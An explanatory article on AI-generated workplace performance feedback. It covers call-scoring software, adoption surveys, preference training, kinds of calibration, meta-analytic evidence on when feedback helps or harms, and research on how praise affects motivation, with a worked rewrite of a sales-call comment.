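# Automated performance feedback at work: how to specify, train and audit it so that work improves

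## What automated performance feedback is and what calibration means

Automated performance feedback is information about how well a person works, produced by software and given to that person or to a manager. The software may count, transcribe, score or comment. In many newer products, a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does most of the reading and writing. Employers use such software to check quality, write appraisals, set pay and train staff, and one product often does several of these.

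*Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) relays a whistleblower's account, first published by The Guardian, of how a British firm that advises the public on wills, probate and estates scores its staff's calls with clients. A system from OpenAI records each call, assesses more than 50 aspects of it and gives it a percentage score. Managers receive pass and fail marks and use them to analyse each employee's performance. The whistleblower called this "oppressive and dystopian". The firm replied that it can now review every conversation and so coach staff with better information, that nobody had lodged a formal complaint, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative mention of the system. These statements concern how staff feel about the scoring, and neither side offered evidence on whether staff now advise clients better.

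Renzo Bahala, a trainee at the outsourcing firm Concentrix in the Philippines, told Rest of World in 2024 that software scores his tone and pitch, the mood of the call, his use of positive language, whether he talks over the caller, how long he keeps the caller on hold and how fast he settles the problem. He gets a demerit if he stutters or departs from the script. A manager sometimes double-checks. His base pay is fixed, but he can lose his incentives or his job if he repeatedly scores low. He has learned to nudge customers into saying "yes", "perfect" and "great" because those words score well. This presumably raises his scores without helping the customer much.

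### Four kinds of tool

A feedback tool, broadly defined, is any software that evaluates a person's work and reports on it to that person or their manager. Most fall into four kinds, though vendors bundle them.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and activity analytics | Recordings, transcripts, messages, hold times, sometimes screen contents | Scores, pass or fail marks, rankings, alerts, comments | Managers and quality staff, often the worker too |
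| Review-drafting tools | A manager's notes, goals, colleagues' comments, work records | Draft text for an appraisal | The manager, then the employee |
| Chat coaches | The employee's own account of a goal or a situation | Questions, advice, plans, wording to try | The employee |
| Practice simulators with feedback | The employee's side of a rehearsed conversation | Replies from a simulated customer or colleague, then comments or a score | The employee, sometimes a trainer |

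Call analytics is the oldest and best documented of the four. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, reviewed the technical documentation of Genesys, the leading vendor, and several competitors. The products can check which phrases an agent uses and label a conversation positive or negative, and some vendors claim to rate friendliness and empathy from tone of voice. Dashboards and alerts flag "outliers" for coaching. Some systems also instruct the agent during the call. Christl could establish what the software can do but not how employers set it up, and one company might use a product to coach agents privately while another uses it to rank them publicly.

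The main selling point of automated feedback is coverage. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) explains that supervisors used to judge an agent on a sample of calls, whereas software can score all of them. This removes the risk that an agent's worst call of the month happens to be in the sample, but it doesn't correct errors that repeat. If a program misreads an agent's accent, it will do so on every call, and averaging over a thousand calls won't remove the error. Many of the union representatives Pannini and Benassi interviewed suspected something like this, but they couldn't confirm it because workers could not see the scoring criteria.

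Review-drafting tools work from much less information. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* (Dellarocas, 2026) reports that many managers now use AI to polish the narrative part of an appraisal, often by pasting some notes into a general chatbot. The chatbot has no access to the work itself. It can turn three vague remarks into three fluent paragraphs, which helps a manager meet a deadline but may not help the employee understand what to change.

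A chat coach has a similar limit because it usually relies on the worker's own account of the work. If a worker misdescribes a quarrel with a colleague, the advice will fit the description and may not fit what happened. A practice simulator observes the performance directly, but the conversation is invented, and skill in handling a simulated angry customer may not carry over to a real one.

### How common the tools are in 2026

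The strongest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the US, 90% of managers said their firms had tools for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports from the same survey that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan (*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 2025).

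In these survey figures, "evaluation" means setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or keeping a leaderboard, with or without AI. The list of uses doesn't include drafting appraisals or coaching. More than three-quarters of the US managers also said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 listed tools. That is a lot of tools, and the answers may partly reflect how the managers read the questions. The figures come from the OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, published in February 2025, so the answers predate the current generation of language models.

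Workers report far less automated monitoring than managers do. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which draws on a 2024 survey of European workers, 17% said that a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent, rising to 35% in financial services. European managers surveyed by the OECD reported monitoring tools in 67% of firms. Both figures can be correct, because a manager answers yes if the firm has the tool anywhere, while a worker answers yes only if it noticeably affects their own job, and some workers will not know about it. A separate survey by the European Commission (2025) of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU states is consistent with the lower figure. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports from that survey that software automatically allocates working time for 24% of workers, and describes automatic evaluation of performance as less common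 than other forms of algorithmic management.

Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. The recording "typically" includes sentiment analysis, software that labels the emotional tone of speech, so software probably scores the calls of a somewhat smaller share. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related measures can move the variable part of pay by up to 40%.

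For review-drafting tools, the evidence comes mostly from companies. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026) reports a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33% of whom had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. The article's comparison with 41% a year earlier is not evidence of the drop it reports, because the 41% comes from another company's survey, which asked different people a differently worded question. That was most likely the email-software firm ZeroBounce's survey of 1,000 US professionals, described in Tech Edition's *Managers increasingly turn to AI for performance reviews* (2025).

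A third company survey, commissioned by the careers site Resume Builder in June 2025, found a higher figure. Of the 1,342 US managers polled, 65% used AI at work, 94% of those used it for decisions about their staff, and 91% of that group used it to assess performance, or about 56% of the whole sample. The poll ran online and included only people with a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree. It also did not define "assess". Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) cautioned that managers might have been organising data for a review or asking ChatGPT for a verdict. Between a third and a little over half of managers have probably used AI for some part of an appraisal, depending heavily on what one counts.

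*The State of AI in HR 2026* (SHRM, 2026), from the US association of HR professionals, reports that 46% of organisations expected to use AI in HR during the year. House (2026), in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*, gives the sample as more than 1,900 HR professionals. HR includes hiring and payroll, so the figure overstates the use of AI for feedback, but it may also miss managers who use a chatbot for reviews without telling HR.

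Adoption of chat coaches and practice simulators is the hardest to measure, and no comparable survey of dedicated products seems to exist. The closest is a Predictive Index poll, reported by CIO Dive, of 399 managers and 208 chief executives and business leaders. Of the managers, 72% called public AI tools useful for preparing for difficult conversations, and 44% had typed employees' names and performance details into them.

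### How a language model comes to write feedback

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. When given a call transcript, a checklist and an instruction to mark each item pass or fail, it continues the text with marks and comments. A model used this way is called a model grader. This process doesn't guarantee that the marks are correct. For example, a model told to list three strengths will tend to list three, even if the call had none.

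A model fresh from this first stage is poor at following instructions, so developers adjust it further. Preference training is the adjustment of a model towards responses that people, or another model standing in for them, rate higher. In a common version, people see two answers to the same request and pick one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts the pick. If answer A gets the number *a* and answer B gets *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

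1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

which comes to 50% when the numbers are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. Finally the developers change the language model so that answers with high numbers become more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the picks directly.

Both versions of the training reward feedback for being chosen over an alternative. A person comparing two pieces of feedback can tell which reads better but not which would lead to better calls next month, and may simply prefer the more flattering one.

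### Three meanings of calibration

Calibration means agreement between a judgement and what it is supposed to track. In work on performance feedback, the word refers to three kinds of agreement, so people who discuss "a calibration problem" sometimes mean different problems.

*Self-assessment calibration* is the match between how well people think they perform and how well they actually perform. An agent has poor self-assessment calibration if she believes she is among the best on the team but her resolution rate is near the bottom.

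*Rater calibration* is how closely a human or machine rater's scores match an agreed standard. If trained reviewers pass 70% of calls on "confirmed the caller's identity" and software using the same checklist passes 90% of the same calls, the software's rater calibration is poor because it is too lenient.

*Praise calibration* is how closely the praise given matches the praise the work warrants. A tool that calls a routine password reset "outstanding" is poorly calibrated.

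Feedback on a single call can be right on one of these and wrong on the others. Suppose the software gives a call 62 out of 100 and expert reviewers also give it 62. The agent had guessed 85. The comment under the score begins "Fantastic work!", and he reads it and skips the number. The praise was inaccurate, and he still overrates his work as much as before. Fixing the scoring model would not help him, because its rating was already accurate.

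HR departments use "calibration" in a fourth sense, for meetings in which managers compare the ratings they have given and bring them into line. Vendors now sell AI for this purpose, and TechIntelPro's *Lattice report 2026 HR balances performance engagement and AI* presents it as a way to help managers compare reviews and identify biases. These meetings are closest to rater calibration, but they may align managers only with one another, so the managers could agree and still all rate too generously.

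### Liking feedback, finding it useful and working better

Studies of feedback often report results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose agents without a tool resolve an average of 40 cases a week, agents with it average 43, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *d* = (43 − 40) / 10 = 0.3. If the results follow a bell curve, the average agent with the tool does better than about 62% of agents without it. If the standard deviation were 5, the same three extra cases would give a *d* of 0.6. On a measure like this one, where higher is better, a negative *d* means the group with the tool did worse, which sometimes happens with feedback.

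Because *d* has no units, it allows comparison between quite different measures, but this also makes it easy to forget what was measured. Satisfaction, perceived usefulness and performance are different outcomes, and a feedback tool can raise one without the others. For example, a tool could have a *d* of 0.6 on "I found the feedback helpful" and a *d* of zero on cases resolved. High ratings from users therefore don't show whether a tool improves the work, which is what matters to anyone who builds, buys or judges one.

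Staff can be content without knowing how well they are doing. In *Performance reviews* (Wilson, 2026), Gabrielle Arbic, a communications specialist at the employee-survey company Amélio, describes teams that score their relationship with the manager high and the feedback low, where people "feel supported and still have no idea where they stand". Arbic's example of such feedback is "be more proactive", which sounds like advice but doesn't tell anyone what to do differently. This is a practitioner's observation, not the result of a study.

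How useful people find a tool can also depend on things other than the tool. In Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* (2026), 33% of employees whose managers actively support AI use strongly endorsed its effect on their productivity and efficiency, compared with 9% of other employees. Gallup asked about AI at work in general, not about feedback tools, and supportive managers may help people get more out of the software. But the answers are opinions about productivity, so an employer could not tell from them how much more anyone produced.

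*AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment among support staff at a US software company. Agents who chose to consult frequent AI-generated feedback improved on a performance measure, but adding a comparison with colleagues made the gain smaller. Measured improvement is better evidence than any satisfaction score. However, agents who choose to open their feedback may be keener to improve than those who don't, so an employer who makes everybody read it should not count on the same gain. Better work with a tool also doesn't always mean better unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task later without the tool. An agent who reads live prompts off a screen may serve callers well but be no more skilled when the prompts are unavailable.

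## Choosing what the feedback should draw attention to

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists took it as settled that feedback improves performance. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) traces this belief largely to Edward Thorndike and R. B. Ammons. Thorndike's law of effect treats good news as a reward that strengthens right behaviour and bad news as a punishment that weakens wrong behaviour, so either should help. Ammons's influential 1956 review concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation. Its support for the claim about motivation was thin, because Ammons wrongly treated the fact that people often like to receive feedback as evidence that it makes them perform better. The review also passed over unfavourable results. For example, it mentioned that S. L. Pressey's mechanical device, which immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice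 answers were correct, improved learning in most cases, but not that it worsened learning in others, including Russian vocabulary.

### An average gain with many losses

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, tested the belief with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. They looked at feedback interventions, meaning deliberate acts of giving people information about how they perform a task. They found roughly 3,000 papers and technical reports, but included only studies that compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, measured performance and not just attitudes, had at least ten participants and gave enough figures to calculate an effect size. Studies also had to keep feedback separate from other treatments, because if a company introduces feedback and a bonus on the same day, nobody can tell which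 of them raised output.

Only 131 papers met the inclusion criteria. They yielded 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations of 12,652 people, some of whom were measured repeatedly. Requiring a comparison group makes the result more trustworthy but excludes many workplace studies, because a firm that introduces feedback usually gives it to everyone.

The average effect was *d* = 0.41, a moderate gain, yet 38% of the effects were negative. Both are possible because the effects varied widely. Their variance was 0.97, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.98, so zero lies 0.41 / 0.98 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution, about 34% of values lie below that point, which is close to the share Kluger and DeNisi found. Roughly a quarter would fall below −0.2, so many of the losses were more than trivial.

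Some of this spread is due to chance. The average comparison rests on 23,663 / 607 ≈ 39 observations, and two groups of about 20 people will differ a little even if the feedback does nothing. With samples that small, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.1 in effect sizes. But if feedback always had a true effect of 0.41 and results varied only by chance, only about 10% of the comparisons would be negative. Feedback must really have helped in some studies and hurt in others.

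The 38% may overstate the risk for employers, because 91 of the 607 effects came from one psychologist, Mario Mikulincer, whose experiments on helplessness gave people extreme failure feedback. No sensible tool would do this on purpose. But even if all 91 effects were negative, removing them would still leave about 27% of the rest negative.

### How feedback moves attention

To explain the losses, Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory, which starts with people comparing feedback with a standard. Suppose an agent aims to resolve 80% of calls without a second contact, and her manager tells her she resolves 65%. She sees a gap of 15 percentage points.

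The gap affects her behaviour only if she attends to it, and her attention is limited. *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care* reports that, in a pilot trial of asthma care in British general practices, most of the staff interviewed had not studied the feedback reports prepared for them. One doctor had briefly picked up the latest report and put it on a to-do list. When call-scoring software comments on every call, workers will presumably often neglect its feedback too.

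If the agent does attend to the gap, she can get rid of it in several ways. She can work harder or try another method. She can also decide that 65% is good enough, dismiss the figure as wrong, or give up on the goal. All of these close the gap in her mind, but only working harder or differently can raise her resolution rate. Similarly, an agent who learns that she has beaten the target may aim higher or ease off.

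Which response she chooses depends partly on where the feedback sends her attention, and the theory arranges the possibilities in a hierarchy:

- At the bottom are the details of the task, such as which question to ask when a caller reports a failed payment.
- In the middle is the task as a whole, and how much effort to put into closing the gap.
- At the top is the self, including how competent she is and what her manager thinks of her.

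People at work normally attend to the middle of this hierarchy. When a gap appears they try harder, and if that fails, their attention may move down to the details, where they look for a better method, or up to the self. Attention to the self takes mental capacity away from the task and provokes feelings that can interfere with the work. On a simple task this may do no harm, and may even help, as an audience can. Attention to details can also make performance worse for a while, as when a fluent agent starts monitoring every phrase. It helps mainly when the feedback also shows the agent what to do differently.

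The theory may also explain why positive and negative feedback did not differ in their average effect on performance, a result that surprised many people. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that people react to feedback in two ways at once. The more favorable the feedback is relative to the standard, the more pleasant it feels and the more their minds wander from the task. The larger the gap in either direction, the more aroused they become and the more they think about the task. These reactions can affect performance differently, so knowing whether feedback is positive or negative doesn't tell an employer much about how performance will change.

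### Which features went with larger effects

The theory predicts that feedback helps less the closer it draws attention to the self. To test this, Kluger and DeNisi had each study coded for features of the feedback, the task and the setting, then compared the average effects of studies with and without each feature. A feature associated with a larger or smaller effect is called a moderator.

| Moderator | Average *d* where present or high | Average *d* where absent or low |
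|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback shows change since the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| A goal accompanies the feedback | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| A computer delivers the feedback | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Feedback is discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| The setting threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| The task is complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |

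For threat to self-esteem and task complexity, the columns compare the highest and lowest quarters of studies. The moderator analyses cover fewer than 607 effects and have a lower overall average, so both figures in a row can be below 0.41.

Most of these findings fit the theory. Feedback that shows the correct solution or the change since last time keeps attention on the task, whereas praise, discouragement and threats draw it to the person. The result for feedback from computers also fits if we assume that people in these older experiments felt less judged by a machine than by an experimenter. That advantage may not carry over to a language model that greets the agent by name and praises her.

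Task complexity makes the largest difference in the table. Feedback hardly helped on the most complex tasks, and a difficult sales negotiation is more complex than most laboratory exercises. Kluger and DeNisi observe that the people who probably need feedback most therefore benefit least from the usual kind.

### How far to trust the comparisons

All the moderator results compare one set of studies with another. Nobody randomly assigned studies to include praise or leave it out, so the studies may also have differed in other ways. Suppose praise has no effect, but researchers interested in praise tended to use hard puzzles while others used simple drills. Studies with praise would then show smaller gains because of the puzzles. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the coders recorded the feature responsible. Some rows also rest on few effects: 37 for feedback with goals, 49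 for discouraging feedback and 50 for feedback on change.

The theory is about attention, but the coders judged the content of the feedback and the situation, so one has to infer what participants were thinking about. A simpler explanation is that praise often carries little information. People can learn how to do better from a correct solution, but not from "well done". Both explanations predict most of the table, but they differ on what happens when praise is added to a comment that already contains a useful correction. The praise could do harm if attention is what matters, but should make no difference if information is. Experiments that add or remove praise while holding the rest constant can settle this better than any comparison between studies.

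Many of the experiments also used short laboratory tasks, such as puzzles, memory tests and reaction times, in which participants had no career at stake and did not answer to a manager. Kluger and DeNisi admit that they have no good theory of how tasks differ, and do not know why feedback on tennis should work differently from feedback on managing a team. The figure of 0.41 is therefore a poor forecast for a call centre. The wide spread of effects is more informative, because it shows that no particular feedback can be assumed to help.

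### What later syntheses found

Multi-source feedback, often called 360-degree feedback, gives managers ratings from their boss, colleagues and direct reports. Smither, London and Reilly (2005), in *Does performance improve following multisource feedback?*, combined 24 studies that followed managers over time and found that their ratings generally improved only a little. The gain was about 0.15 in ratings by direct reports and by supervisors, and 0.05 in ratings by colleagues. Even these small gains may overstate the effect of the feedback, since such studies often have no comparison group and managers may improve with experience anyway. Baldwin (2012) followed 5,128 people through four rounds of multi-source feedback over three years and found substantially weaker change than that.

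Results from education are more encouraging. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 994 effects from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.48, again with wide variation. This is much less than people in the field had come to expect. John Hattie and Helen Timperley had reported 0.79 in 2007, as the critical blog post *Feedback Revisited* points out. Advice to employers has sometimes relied on the older, larger figures. For example, the Center for Evidence-Based Management's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019) cites 0.73 from Hattie's earlier work to support its conclusion that feedback can have a large effect.

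In education, the effect of feedback depended heavily on what it contained. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, feedback on whether an answer was right or wrong 0.46, and feedback that also explained the task and how to approach it 0.99. Wisniewski and colleagues also found larger effects on cognitive and motor skills than on motivation and behaviour. The larger effect of more informative feedback fits the simpler explanation of Kluger and DeNisi's results at least as well as it fits the attention theory. These findings are also a reason for caution at work, where much feedback aims to change behaviour that people already know how to produce, such as reading out a legal notice on every call.

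The best evidence from actual jobs comes from health care. *Audit and feedback*, published in 2025 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, covers 292 randomised trials in which someone measured health professionals' practice and reported the results to them. This is quite close to what call-scoring software does. Most of the recipients were doctors, and the usual targets were prescribing and ordering tests. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points. If doctors ordered a recommended test for 60 of every 100 patients who should have it, the median gain would raise this to about 63. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of cases the feedback achieved nothing or made things worse.

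A weighted average that takes account of the size of the trials came out higher, at 6.2 points, with an odds ratio of 1.47. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1.47 means that feedback raised the odds of correct practice by 47%. A standard formula converts this roughly into an effect size:

*d* ≈ ln(1.47) × √3 / π ≈ 0.21.

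That is about half of Kluger and DeNisi's average, and it may still overstate the effect of feedback, because many trials combined feedback with something else. More than half of the trial groups also received education, for example. A small effect can be worth having if feedback is cheap and the practice matters, but the trials with doctors don't support a vendor's promise that feedback alone will transform a team.

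Newer research still leaves open the possibility that feedback does harm. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (2025) pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce care that patients don't need. On average, feedback seemed to reduce such care slightly, with an odds ratio of 0.82 (below 1 is an improvement). The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, ran from 0.48 to 1.40, so a clinic that adopted this kind of feedback might see a large drop in unnecessary care or a noticeable rise. This range is only a rough guide because the evidence was of low certainty.

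Cochrane also found larger effects when feedback measured the individual rather than the team, compared performance with top colleagues or a benchmark, came partly through a respected colleague whom the recipient knew, allowed some interaction and included an action plan. Comparison with the average of all colleagues made no clear difference, and neither did the number of measures. These findings again come mostly from comparisons between studies, so they have the same weakness as those of 1996. However, some trials randomly compared one design with another, and they support comparing recipients with their peers rather than giving no comparison, and helping them find and act on the most important items.

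### Two disagreements that affect the design

The syntheses differ on who gains most. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more on simple and familiar tasks, which suggests that beginners gain least. Baldwin found the fastest improvement among novices and people who started with low ratings, and Cochrane's trials showed larger gains where performance was initially poor. Baldwin's result may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise next time by luck alone. Regression to the mean can't explain the Cochrane result, because the trials' comparison groups would benefit from it too.

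These findings can probably be reconciled, because people can perform poorly for different reasons. A doctor who orders a certain test too rarely usually knows how to order it but has forgotten the guideline or disagrees with it, so the doctor can improve a lot without learning much. A new salesperson who can't handle objections has a lot to learn and won't learn it from a score. A tool should therefore try to distinguish an omitted step from a missing skill. For complex tasks, CEBMa recommends learning goals, such as trying out two ways of answering an objection, instead of targets for results.

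The evidence on comparison with colleagues is also mixed. Thorndike noted that school grades can hold back learning, and suspected that comparison with others was partly to blame. In the experiment Nordqvist described, support agents gained less from AI feedback when it included such a comparison. But Cochrane's trials favour it. The results may differ because the comparisons serve different purposes. A doctor who is told that the best practices prescribe correctly for 90% of patients can use that figure as an achievable standard, while an agent who is told that she ranks 14th of 20 learns mainly where she stands as a person. This explanation is plausible, but the trials don't establish it, and doctors may simply be less threatened by such figures than call-centre agents whose pay depends on them.

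*Performance feedback* (2025), a newer review, also differs from Kluger and DeNisi on the effects of positive and negative feedback. It concludes that positive feedback consistently improves performance, while negative feedback does so only under favourable conditions, in particular a good relationship between supervisor and employee. Positive feedback can simply be an accurate report that someone met the standard, without praise of the person. Software has no such relationship with the employee, so it is even more important that its reports of a shortfall stick closely to the task.

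### Rewriting a comment on a sales call

The following comment is invented, but a language model with a vague instruction will readily produce something like it:

> Great energy on this call, Dana! You're a natural communicator. Your discovery score was 58, which ranks you 14th of 20 on the team. Going forward, try to be more consultative and dig deeper into the customer's needs, as gaps like this can cost us deals.

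"Discovery" is sales jargon for finding out what the customer needs. Dana learns that she is a natural communicator who communicates worse than 13 of her colleagues, and she doesn't learn what to do on the next call. A better comment would be:

> Our standard is to ask who approves the purchase before quoting a price. On this call, you quoted the price at 6:40 without asking first. You asked in time on 4 of your last 10 calls, up from 1 of the 10 before. The team's best salespeople do so on 9 of 10. On your next call, ask "Who else needs to agree to this?" before you open the price list.

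The comment now opens with the standard, because without one Dana will judge her performance against a standard of her own. Kluger and DeNisi advise employers to give feedback only with goals. The average effect was 0.51 in studies that did so and 0.30 in studies that did not. The team must know the standard before the call. If Dana first learns of it when the software marks her down, she may reasonably call the feedback unfair, and CEBMa reports experimental evidence that perceived fairness affects whether feedback improves performance.

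The revised comment replaces "Be more consultative" with one action that anyone can hear on the recording. Feedback did very little for complex tasks in the 1996 data. Selling is complex, but asking a particular question is simple, so breaking the job into such steps might recover some of the benefit. This is an inference from the moderator results, and the meta-analysis did not test it. Cochrane's direct comparisons give firmer support for confining the comment to one step, because they favour feedback that helps people act on a high priority. The time stamp lets Dana check the claim herself, which should make it harder to dismiss and easier to correct if the software is wrong.

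The revised feedback replaces the score of 58, which doesn't identify an error, with a count of how often Dana asked in time and the change since the previous ten calls. Studies in which feedback showed change had roughly twice the average effect of the others. Using the count also credits Dana's real progress without calling her a natural. The revision omits the compliments because feedback with praise had a lower effect, though how much praise good work deserves is a separate question that experiments have tested directly. It also omits the warning about lost deals because the warning contained nothing Dana could use, and discouraging feedback was the only kind in the table with a negative average effect.

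Replacing her rank with the record of the best sellers is the least certain of these changes. It follows Cochrane's finding on top performers, but 9 out of 10 could seem unattainable to someone who manages 1 out of 10. For that person, the tool could omit the comparison and propose an easier goal, such as asking on three of the next ten calls.

The last sentence tells Dana which words to say and when. In Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback that included the correct solution was associated with larger effects, as were detailed explanations in education and action plans in health care. Because these findings agree across quite different settings, the next action is the best-supported part of the comment.

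The specification needs five fields: the standard, what happened on this call, the recent trend, an optional benchmark and the next action. The employer should write the standard in advance so that the model doesn't invent one for each call. Ordinary software can count the calls, so the model only has to find the relevant moment and phrase the comment. The tool should leave out any field it has no data for, such as the trend for someone on her first day. If the call met the standard, the tool should report that plainly and not look for a fault.

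None of this helps if the standard is bad. Asking who approves a purchase may not lead to more sales. If it doesn't, the improved comment will make Dana better at something useless, like the Concentrix trainee who learned to coax customers into saying "perfect". Kluger and DeNisi end their advice by urging practitioners to test feedback instead of assuming that it works. An employer could send the old comment to a random half of the sales team and the new one to the other half, then compare how often each half asks the question and how much each sells.

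## Deciding how much praise a piece of work warrants

The revised comment on Dana's sales call left out the compliments because feedback with praise had smaller average effects, but that doesn't settle how much praise an excellent call deserves. Most experiments that tested praise directly used children, and many measured how much people wanted to continue with a puzzle rather than how well they worked.

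Psychologists usually define praise as a positive evaluation of someone's products, performance or attributes. By that definition "Superb forecast!" is praise, whereas "Your forecast came within 2% of actual sales" is information. An employee needs the information whether or not the tool also praises the work.

### What makes praise motivating

In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Henderlong and Lepper (2002) tried to explain why praise increases intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, in some experiments and reduces it in others. They concluded that the effect depends on whether the recipient believes the praise, whether it feels controlling, what it implies about the cause of the success, what it conveys about competence and what standard it sets.

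Praise first has to be believable, since people presumably gain nothing from a compliment they dismiss. Henderlong and Lepper found hardly any direct evidence on this, though they suspected that people most easily dismiss praise that is very general or effusive. If they are right, employees will soon stop believing a tool that calls every report "excellent".

Praise can also suggest that the evaluator had low expectations. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, two adults took an ability test and then solved a related task. The evaluators praised one of them warmly and told the other only that the answers were right. The praised participants typically concluded that they had done badly on the ability test, apparently reasoning that the evaluators must have expected little of them. This effect depended on seeing someone else succeed without praise. Henderlong and Lepper thought such a clear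 comparison would be rare in a classroom, but it could be more common in an office where colleagues compare their automated comments.

In another experiment with adults, Pittman and colleagues told some participants that they were doing really well at a puzzle compared with most others. These participants later spent more of their free time on the puzzle than people who got no feedback. This effect disappeared when the experimenter added that he could use their data if they kept it up. Praise from an automated tool may lose its effect in the same way if the tool writes "Great call, keep this up to protect your bonus".

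Specific praise also seems to work better than general praise. In a study by Scheer, children did better after hearing "Great! I like the way you are sorting by shape" than after "Great!" or no praise. Praise given during a task may hurt performance, though. Baumeister and colleagues said "Very good!" to undergraduates whenever they reached a target score in a driving task, and their scores then dropped. Scores also dropped when the praise came at random moments, so the cause probably wasn't just the decline that tends to follow an unusually good stretch. The researchers suggested that praise makes people self-conscious, which disrupts skills they normally perform automatically. Software that coaches agents during live calls should probably hold praise until the call ends.

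### Praise for ability and praise for effort

*Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) describes the best-known experiments on praise. In the first, 128 American fifth graders, aged 10 to 12, worked on ten visual puzzles. The experimenters told all of them that they had done very well, then told some "You must be smart at these problems" and others "You must have worked hard at these problems". A control group heard neither sentence.

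The children then chose which kind of problems to try next. Of those praised for intelligence, 67% chose problems that would make them look good over problems they would learn from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort and about half of the control group. All the children then did badly on a harder set and tried a third set that was as easy as the first. On average, the intelligence group solved 0.92 fewer problems than at the start, the effort group solved 1.21 more, and the control group barely changed. In a second experiment, with 51 children, Mueller and Dweck found no difference between the groups in enjoyment or persistence before any failure, so the harm seemed to appear only after a setback.

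The gap in scores between the two praise groups is *d* ≈ 1.35, more than three times the average effect of feedback in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis. That is a surprisingly large effect for one sentence, and it should be easy to reproduce. Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, tried to reproduce it in a series of studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. Their close replication found a borderline effect on scores after failure (*p* = .049) and no effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and attribution. Two further studies found no effect on scores. The difference might be cultural, and Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching "Growth Mindsets" to Motivate Students* notes that people have questioned the methods of both the failed replications and the original work. Even so, the original figures are no longer a sound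 basis for designing a product.

There is less evidence on adults than on children, and it doesn't clearly favour praising effort. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) observed that most research had used only children. In an earlier experiment by Koestner and colleagues, college students praised for above-average ability spent more time on a puzzle task and performed better than those praised for hard work. The researchers didn't test what happened after failure, and Henderlong and Lepper suggest that students who had come for course credit may have been embarrassed to look hard-working.

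A simpler reason for a feedback tool not to praise ability or effort is that it usually can't observe either. It can observe that an analyst checked the figures against a second source, so it should praise that.

### When praise exaggerates

Managers may be tempted to exaggerate their praise when an employee lacks confidence, as adults do with children. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, asked 712 adults, mostly Dutch parents, what they would say to various imaginary children. The researchers counted praise as inflated if it contained a word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem and 18% for children with high self-esteem. Recordings of 114 parents at home showed a similar tendency.

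Brummelman and colleagues had 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful" or didn't comment on it. The children could then choose easy or difficult pictures to draw. Children with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures after being told "incredibly beautiful" than after being told "beautiful", while children with high self-esteem chose more.

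The difference was statistically clear only for children at least 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem or at least 0.5 above it. If self-esteem follows a bell curve, the exaggeration discouraged about 10% of the children and encouraged about 31%. The children found the two notes equally sincere, so asking employees whether a tool's praise sounds sincere might not reveal this harm.

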